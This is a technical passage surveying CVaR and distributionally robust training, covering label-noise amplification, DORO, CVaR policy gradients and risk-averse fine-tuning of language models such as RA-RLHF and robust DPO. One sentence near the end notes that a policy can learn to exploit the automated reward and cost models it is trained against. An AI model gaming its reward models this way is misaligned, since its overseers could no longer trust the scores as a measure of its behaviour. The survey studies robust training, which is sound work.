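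Scattered errors also make predictions less confident under CVaR training, even if the model cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. The predicted label doesn't change, as with the unpredictable relapses. With 2% errors on otherwise easy inputs, the probability given to the correct label falls from 0.98 under ERM to 0.80 under CVaR at α = 0.1. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of input, or the model is too simple to fit all the data, the decision boundary can move as well.

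### How strongly the weights amplify errors

CVaR at least limits each weight to 1/α, while chi-square and Kullback-Leibler weights keep rising with the loss. Suppose that 2% of examples are mislabelled, 8% are correctly labelled but hard, with a loss of 2, and the remaining 90% have a loss of 0.1. The table gives each group's share of the total weight, with both radii matched to α = 0.1 (ρ = 4.5 for chi-square and log 10 for Kullback-Leibler).

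| Objective | Loss on errors | Errors | Genuine hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | any | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| CVaR | 5 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| CVaR | 10 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Chi-square | 5 | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Chi-square | 10 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 5 | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 10 | 73% | 5% | 22% |

Doubling the loss on the mislabelled examples doesn't change the CVaR weights. Under the other two objectives, it reduces the weight on the correctly labelled hard examples, and under Kullback-Leibler they end up with less weight than in ordinary training.

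Limiting an example's weight does not limit its influence, because its gradient can still be large. Mulumudi and colleagues calculate how the CVaR solution changes when copies of a single example replace a small share of the data. In their result, as in training, the example's gradient counts only if the example is in the tail, where it is multiplied by 1/α.

They also show that the threshold becomes very sensitive to bad data when few losses lie near VaR, and they conclude that the model's tolerance for bad data then collapses. Their equations do not support this conclusion in general. When the threshold is eliminated from the equations, the model's response to bad data stays bounded as long as the tail losses have enough curvature, because moving the threshold has little effect on the model when few losses lie near it.

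### The COMPAS experiment

In the paper that introduced DORO, Zhai and colleagues looked for this problem in COMPAS, a reoffending dataset with 5,049 training cases. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and the chi-square objective. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Their training and test losses still fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

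Zhai and colleagues then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest loss, and repeated this from scratch until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both robust methods became stable and, according to Zhai's thesis, did better than ERM.

This does not prove that the deleted cases were errors. Reoffending is hard to predict, and ERM classified only 69% of the test cases correctly. If its training accuracy was similar, it misclassified about 1,500 training cases, and most of the 1,000 deleted cases were probably among them. Many may have had recorded outcomes that were correct but unexpected. Deleting a fifth of the data this way makes the task easier for any method that concentrates on high losses. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove good cases and leave bad ones.

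A second test avoids this ambiguity. Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset and retrained all three models. ERM's accuracy fell slightly, while both robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate. At α = 0.5, the tail fraction they chose for CVaR on COMPAS, the examples with flipped labels could receive up to 40% of the total weight. The test shows that label errors can cause the instability, but not that they caused it in the original data.

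### Discarding the worst losses first

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, ignores the very highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. The developer chooses a share ε to discard as well as the tail fraction α. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n examples, compute their losses and sort them.
2. Discard the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
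3. Find the threshold η that minimises the robust objective on the remaining examples.
4. Move the model parameters to reduce this objective, with η held fixed.

For the ten losses of the running example, ε = 0.1 discards the loss of 5.0. CVaR at α = 0.2 then averages the worst 1.8 of the remaining nine losses, which gives (2.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)/1.8 = 1.62 instead of 3.60. An example discarded at one step can count again later. If the batch size is below 1/ε, the number of examples to discard rounds down to zero.

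The guarantee assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of a share 1 − ε of the clean distribution P and a share ε of anything at all. Suppose the p-th moment of the loss under P is at most σ^p. The model that minimises the DORO objective then has an excess risk on the clean distribution of at most order

CVaR: σ · ε^(1 − 1/p)  
chi-square: σ · ε^(1/2 − 1/p), for p > 2,

with constants that depend on α or ρ. At p = 4, cutting the share of bad data to a sixteenth cuts the CVaR bound to an eighth but the chi-square bound only to a half. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these powers of ε without further assumptions.

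The DORO paper also bounds the worst group's clean loss by the larger of three times the DORO objective and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² now bounds the mean squared loss. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 3σ, so the bound can be very loose. Both results require ε to be at least the true share of bad data. The bound on the worst group's loss holds for any model, but the bound on excess risk applies only to the exact minimiser, which is generally hard to find for a neural network.

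The table adds DORO to the earlier comparison of worst-group accuracy, with settings chosen using group labels in the validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons with the corresponding robust method, but the gains over ERM on COMPAS were less than half a percentage point. The clearest improvement was for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy also rose from 83% to 93%. For chi-square on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, although Zhai and colleagues state that DORO improved it throughout.

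DORO made CVaR training on CelebA steadier, but it remained less stable than ERM. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the course of training was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for CVaR-DORO and 8.6 for ERM. DORO's gains, like those of CVaR and chi-square, depended on using group labels to select models. When Zhai and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped to 45.4%, about the same as ERM's.

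CVaR-DORO averages the losses between two quantiles, a measure also called interval CVaR. *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of regression models, minimising interval CVaR is qualitatively robust if and only if the interval excludes some share of the largest losses. Qualitative robustness means that, with enough data, a small change in the population changes the fitted model only slightly, even if that change moves a small share of cases arbitrarily far. Neither ERM nor CVaR is robust in this sense, because ERM discards no examples and CVaR discards only the easy ones. You and Liu also bound the error when an adversary alters part of the sample. Unlike earlier methods, theirs does not filter out unusual inputs first.

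Discarding the top losses generally makes the objective non-convex, even if each loss is convex, and so harder to optimise. You and Liu's error bound also compares the fitted model with a single true model. If a small group follows a different relation from everyone else, trimming may treat its members as outliers.

### The same data with two explanations

On CelebA, DORO worked best with ε = 0.005, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture is close to the true share of bad labels. That share is about 810 of the 162,770 photographs. The smallest group in their experiment, blond men, has 1,387. If the model does badly on blond men, DORO will discard some of their photographs, and nothing in the algorithm prevents this.

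The proof that DORO's rates are optimal shows that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose there are only two models. Model A has a loss of 20 on 1% of the training cases and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 1 on every case. The CVaR at α = 0.1 depends on what the 1% are:

| | The 1% are a genuine group | The 1% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CVaR of model A | 2 | 0 |
| Clean CVaR of model B | 1 | 1 |

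Model B is better in the first case and model A in the second. Both explanations fit the same training distribution, so more data of the same kind can't show which is true. Whichever model a method chooses, its clean CVaR is 1 too high under one of the explanations. DORO with ε = 0.01 discards the 1% and chooses model A, which is correct if those examples are errors but leaves them with a loss of 20 if they are a genuine group. CVaR chooses model B.

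Looking at the inputs as well as the losses can distinguish a high-loss group from labelling errors only with an assumption about how the two differ, since both explanations can fit the same inputs and losses. One might assume, for example, that members of a group resemble one another while errors are scattered, but errors can also be concentrated in one group.

### Assumptions and data that help

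One approach assumes that clean inputs are not too spread out, which limits how far a small share of them can move an average. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use this assumption to separate errors in the training data from a shift that happens afterwards. They argue that putting both into one f-divergence set can be counterproductive, because such objectives may amplify outliers, so they use a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution instead. For linear models with a suitable convex loss, the worst case over this ball equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters, so hard examples get no extra weight. Their algorithm estimates the averages it needs with a method that resists outliers.

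If an adversary replaces a share ε of the examples, the error is of order √ε, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as the number of inputs divided by ε. The method is efficient for linear models, but it protects against small movements of the data rather than a change in the mix of groups.

Known groups also help if the worst case is taken only over the weights of whole groups, because mislabelled examples then cannot be given more weight than the rest of their group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) studies a single neuron trained with squared loss under arbitrary label noise. It gives an efficient algorithm that finds a neuron whose worst-case performance over the groups is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee is weaker if the labels in some group are so noisy that even the best neuron has a high loss there.

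Group labels alone did not protect larger models from label noise in the experiments in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 38 points even though it had group labels for all the training data.

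The paper's own method, POTER, chooses weights using the training examples' features rather than their losses. It needs a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of features. For each label, it computes the smallest total change that would make the training examples' features match those of validation examples, mainly from the minority groups. Training examples that make this change smaller get more weight. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets little weight, because it looks unlike the correctly labelled waterbirds on land. The table compares POTER's worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO and of KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using similar examples.

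| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

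Jo and colleagues also restricted the errors to minority groups. With 60% of those groups' labels wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5%, while POTER's was 78.3%. When most of a group's labels are wrong, relabelling an example to match similar training examples can replace a correct label with a wrong one. The clean validation set still has correct labels for the group.

These experiments did not include CVaR or DORO, so they do not show how much either would gain from the same validation data. POTER's weights also depend on representative validation examples. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when the validation set has no examples from a group, which is when a developer would most want a method that needs no group labels.

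## How is CVaR used to train policies and language models?

In supervised training, changing the parameters θ changes the loss on each example but not which examples occur. In reinforcement learning, θ determines a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Running the policy on a task produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The trajectory's return R is its total reward. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ, but its probability does, so the distribution that CVaR reweights changes whenever training changes the policy. A language model that writes an answer is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A separate reward model usually scores the finished answer.

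Higher returns R are better, so the loss is −R. CVaR is then the mean of the lowest fraction α of returns, and training maximises it. VaR is the return ν at the upper edge of that tail.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Let p_θ(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ. For any quantity g(τ) that does not itself depend on θ,

∇E[g(τ)] = E[g(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ)],

because ∇p = p · ∇log p. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so ∇log p_θ(τ) is the sum of ∇log π_θ(action | state) over the steps. One can compute it without knowing how the environment works.

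For returns, the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula becomes

CVaR_α = max over ν of ν − E[(ν − R)₊]/α.

At the best ν, a small change in ν has no first-order effect, so one can hold it fixed while differentiating in θ:

∇CVaR_α = (1/α) · E[1{R ≤ ν} · (R − ν) · ∇log p_θ(τ)].

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives this gradient for bounded, continuous returns by differentiating the integral that defines CVaR. Trajectories with returns above ν contribute nothing to the gradient. For those with returns below ν, R − ν is negative, so the update makes their actions less likely, and the effect is stronger for lower returns.

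The ordinary policy gradient averages (R − b) · ∇log p_θ(τ) over all trajectories. The baseline b can be any constant, because ∇log p_θ(τ) averages zero over all trajectories. It does not average zero over the tail alone, so for CVaR the baseline has to be ν. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which R is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and α = 0.5. The true gradient is 1, since raising θ by some amount raises every return by that amount. Without the baseline, the formula gives 1 − √(2/π) · θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. (Their supplement prints a plus sign, which would put the failure at θ below −1.25.)

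### A batch of ten returns

Suppose a delivery robot takes either a shortcut or the long way. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 both routes are equally likely, and ∇log p is 0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for the long way. Ten trips have a mean return of 6.3. At α = 0.3 the tail contains the three trips with the lowest returns, and ν is the third-lowest return, 5.

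| Return | Route | Ordinary factor, R − 6.3 | CVaR factor, R − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | shortcut | −8.3 | −7 |
| 4 | long way | −2.3 | −1 |
| 5 | long way | −1.3 | 0 |
| 6 (three trips) | long way | −0.3 each | not used |
| 9 (two trips) | shortcut | 2.7 each | not used |
| 10 (two trips) | shortcut | 3.7 each | not used |

Multiplying each factor by 0.5 or −0.5 and averaging over the ten trips gives an ordinary gradient of +0.45, which makes the shortcut more likely. The CVaR gradient is (−3.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = −1.0, which makes it less likely. If these returns are typical, always taking the shortcut gives a mean return of 7.2 and a CVaR of 1.67, while always taking the long way gives a mean of 5.4 and a CVaR of 4.33.

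Subtracting 20 from every return would not change which route is better, and the correct gradient would still be −1.0. But without the baseline, the estimate would be +1.5 and training would favour the shortcut.

Because ν comes from the same batch, the estimate is biased, as in supervised mini-batch training. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias is at most of order 1/√N for N trajectories.

### The cost in trajectories

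They tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. Waiting to clear several lines at once scores more but risks ending the game early. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, about 50 games counted towards each gradient. Compared with ordinary policy gradient from the same starting point, CVaR training produced a higher CVaR but a lower average score. The CVaR policy avoided creating deep gaps between columns, which can lead to high scores but make the stack taller.

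Optimising a policy for CVaR takes many trajectories because it discards a share 1 − α of them, including all the successes, and because the gradient can vanish if every return in the tail is the same (Luo and Delage, 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*). Greenberg and colleagues called the first problem "blindness to success".

This last problem is severe when rewards only record success or failure. As with the zero-one loss in classification, CVaR stays at its worst value while the policy fails on more than a fraction α of attempts, so the gradient is zero. When the policy fails less often than that, the CVaR gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1/α. A developer who computed CVaR separately for each prompt would therefore get no gradient from the prompts on which a language model fails most.

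There are several partial remedies:

- Importance sampling makes bad trajectories more common and corrects their weights. In Tetris with α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, it more than doubled the speed of convergence, but it requires a simulator whose transition probabilities one can alter.
- Return capping maximises the average of min(R, ν), which is equivalent to maximising CVaR when ν is the optimal threshold. Splitting the capped return into rewards for individual steps lets every trajectory contribute.
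- Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over smaller tail fractions. VaR, unlike CVaR, has a step-by-step decomposition that can learn from all the data, so they combine gradients for both forms. In their tests this substantially improved on the plain CVaR gradient.

The best CVaR policy may also have to depend on the reward collected so far. Further reward raises CVaR only if the return could otherwise end below ν, and only the part up to ν counts. Many methods nevertheless use policies that depend only on the current state, because these are simpler to learn.

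### Optimising for the best outcomes

Learning from successful trajectories is different from optimising for them. An objective that averages the *highest* share α of returns uses the most favourable reweighting from the same set as CVaR. For the ten trips at α = 0.3, it equals (10 + 10 + 9)/3 = 9.67, and it would stay at 9.67 even if the return of −2 became −200.

Such an objective makes sense if a developer can generate many answers and reliably pick out the best, for instance by checking proofs. Maximising the expected best score among k samples has a similar effect because it gives more weight to higher-ranked outcomes. Neither objective is robust in the DRO sense. CVaR gives a lower limit on the mean return under every permitted reweighting, whereas the average of the best outcomes gives an upper limit, so raising that average does not protect a user who sees only one answer.

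### Changes in the environment

A policy trained in a simulator may meet different transition probabilities in use. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret CVaR as protection against such differences. An adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor δ, with the new probabilities still summing to 1 at every step. Along any trajectory, the factors must satisfy

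δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α.

The largest expected cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR_α of the total cost. This follows from the reweighting form, because the product of the factors is the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one. That ratio is at most 1/α, the same limit that the reweighting form places on each weight.

For example, suppose a machine runs for two days, breaks down each day with probability 0.1 and costs 1 per breakdown. At α = 0.05 the adversary has a total factor of 20. It can use a factor of 10 to make the first breakdown certain and the remaining factor of 2 to raise the probability of the second to 0.2, so the expected cost is 1.2. Computing CVaR directly gives the same value. Two breakdowns have probability 0.01 and fill a fifth of the 0.05 tail, and single breakdowns fill the rest, so CVaR is (0.01 × 2 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 1.2. If the adversary could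 use a factor of 20 on each day, both breakdowns would be certain and the cost would be 2. Limiting the total factor over the whole trajectory is therefore much less pessimistic than allowing the full factor at every step.

Chow and colleagues write the factors as functions of the current and previous states only, but in general the adversary also needs to know the earlier history. Suppose the cost is the number of heads in three fair coin flips and the state is just the latest flip. At α = 0.5, the worst case puts equal probability on the four sequences with at least two heads. After a head on the second flip, the third is heads with probability 1/2 if the first was heads and 1 if it was tails. Factors that depend only on the second and third flips cannot produce both probabilities.

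They also propose a dynamic programme that tracks the remaining tail fraction as well as the state. In the machine example, the fraction rises from 0.05 to 0.5 after the first breakdown, because the adversary has used a factor of 10. This decomposition is valid for a fixed policy, but Luo and Delage cite later work by Hau and colleagues showing that CVaR does not decompose step by step when the policy is being optimised. That result casts doubt on the original claim that the programme finds a global optimum.

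For a language model, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so there are no uncertain transitions to perturb. The randomness comes from the prompt and the model's choice of tokens. The risks CVaR protects against therefore depend on whether it reweights prompts, answers or both.

### Fine-tuning against rare harmful answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximises the average score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Very good answers can offset a few harmful ones in this average. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train on the lowest-scoring answers instead. Their method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. It first trains on whole batches, then gradually reduces the share of answers it keeps to α.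 The early phase is meant to let the model learn from high-scoring answers before the tail objective excludes them.

The update only approximates the CVaR gradient. It applies a standard RLHF algorithm to the kept answers and replaces the VaR baseline with one that a second network learns from those answers.

In the tests, models had to continue film reviews positively and online text without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, and higher is better.

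| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

On both toxicity tasks, RA-RLHF's gain over RLHF is several times the standard deviation across three seeds. The film-review result for GPT-2 is much noisier, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, and the GPT-J result comes from one seed. The evaluation selects hard prompts and averages over the answers, so it does not directly measure how often an ordinary prompt leads to a harmful answer.

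Chaudhary and colleagues also report that RA-RLHF outperformed RLHF over all prompts, which is unexpected for a method that gives up average performance to improve the tail. It may have done so because it moved further from the reference model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews with GPT-2. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. A comparison at equal distance from the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from focusing on the tail.

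*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes CVaR over several answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. It describes RA-RLHF as having the same objective, but RA-RLHF's published algorithm ranks answers to different prompts together. The two objectives can differ greatly. If 10% of prompts always lead to a loss of 1 and the rest always lead to a loss of 0, the average per-prompt CVaR is 0.1 at every α, while the CVaR over all prompts and answers is 1 at α = 0.1. The per-prompt version protects against unlucky answers but not against a change in the mix of prompts.

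The method trains a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution at run time. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and α. The gradient has an additional term because the penalty for diverging from the reference model depends on θ. That term averages to zero in ordinary RLHF, but not over the tail.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each of the first three rows of the table shows an RA-RLHF model trained at a single α, and each column shows a tail fraction used for testing. Higher values are better.

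| Training α | Safety, 0.2 | Safety, 0.8 | Reviews, 0.2 | Reviews, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| One model for all α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

Training at α = 0.1 greatly improved the worst fifth of answers on the safety task. The expected drop at the tail fraction of 0.8 appeared only on the film reviews, where the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79, though the standard deviations there are about 0.25. On the other two tasks, the model trained at 0.1 also did better at 0.8 than the model trained at 0.9. Since 0.9 is much closer to 0.8, this suggests that the training at 0.9 did not come close to its optimum.

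The study has no ordinary RLHF baseline, so it does not test whether CVaR training beats average-reward training. Its main scores come from the kind of automated reward and cost models used in training, which a policy can learn to exploit. When another language model judged the outputs, the single model was also broadly comparable to models trained for each α, though the α-specific models were preferred 56% of the time on the safety task at α = 0.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is needed.

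### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π_ref is the reference model, β is a positive constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The data are fixed, as in supervised training, so the f-divergence results apply directly. Three robust versions differ in what the worst case can change.

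*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies Duchi and Namkoong's dual with a Kullback-Leibler ball around the preference data. As in classification, such a ball can put very large weights on mislabelled pairs. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong and that caution can reduce average usefulness.

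*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) is concerned with a new mix of prompts and uses a total variation ball. If the ball allows a share ρ of the probability to move, the worst case takes it from the pairs with the lowest losses and puts it all on the pair with the highest loss:

worst-case loss = ρ · (largest loss) + (1 − ρ) · CVaR at tail fraction 1 − ρ.

Even a small ρ can therefore give one bad pair a large influence.

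*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and answers fixed and changes only the preference probabilities, on the grounds that collecting more data is unlikely to settle disagreements between people. If annotators prefer the first answer with probability q, a chi-square ball of radius ρ, with the factor 1/2 used for this divergence so far, allows any probability within

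√(2ρ · q(1 − q))

of q, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.05, a probability of 0.5 can move by 0.16 and one of 0.9 by 0.09. Training becomes more cautious about disputed pairs, and no pair gains weight at another's expense. But if q is recorded as exactly 1, the ball allows no change at all, so a wrong label entered with full certainty stays as it is.
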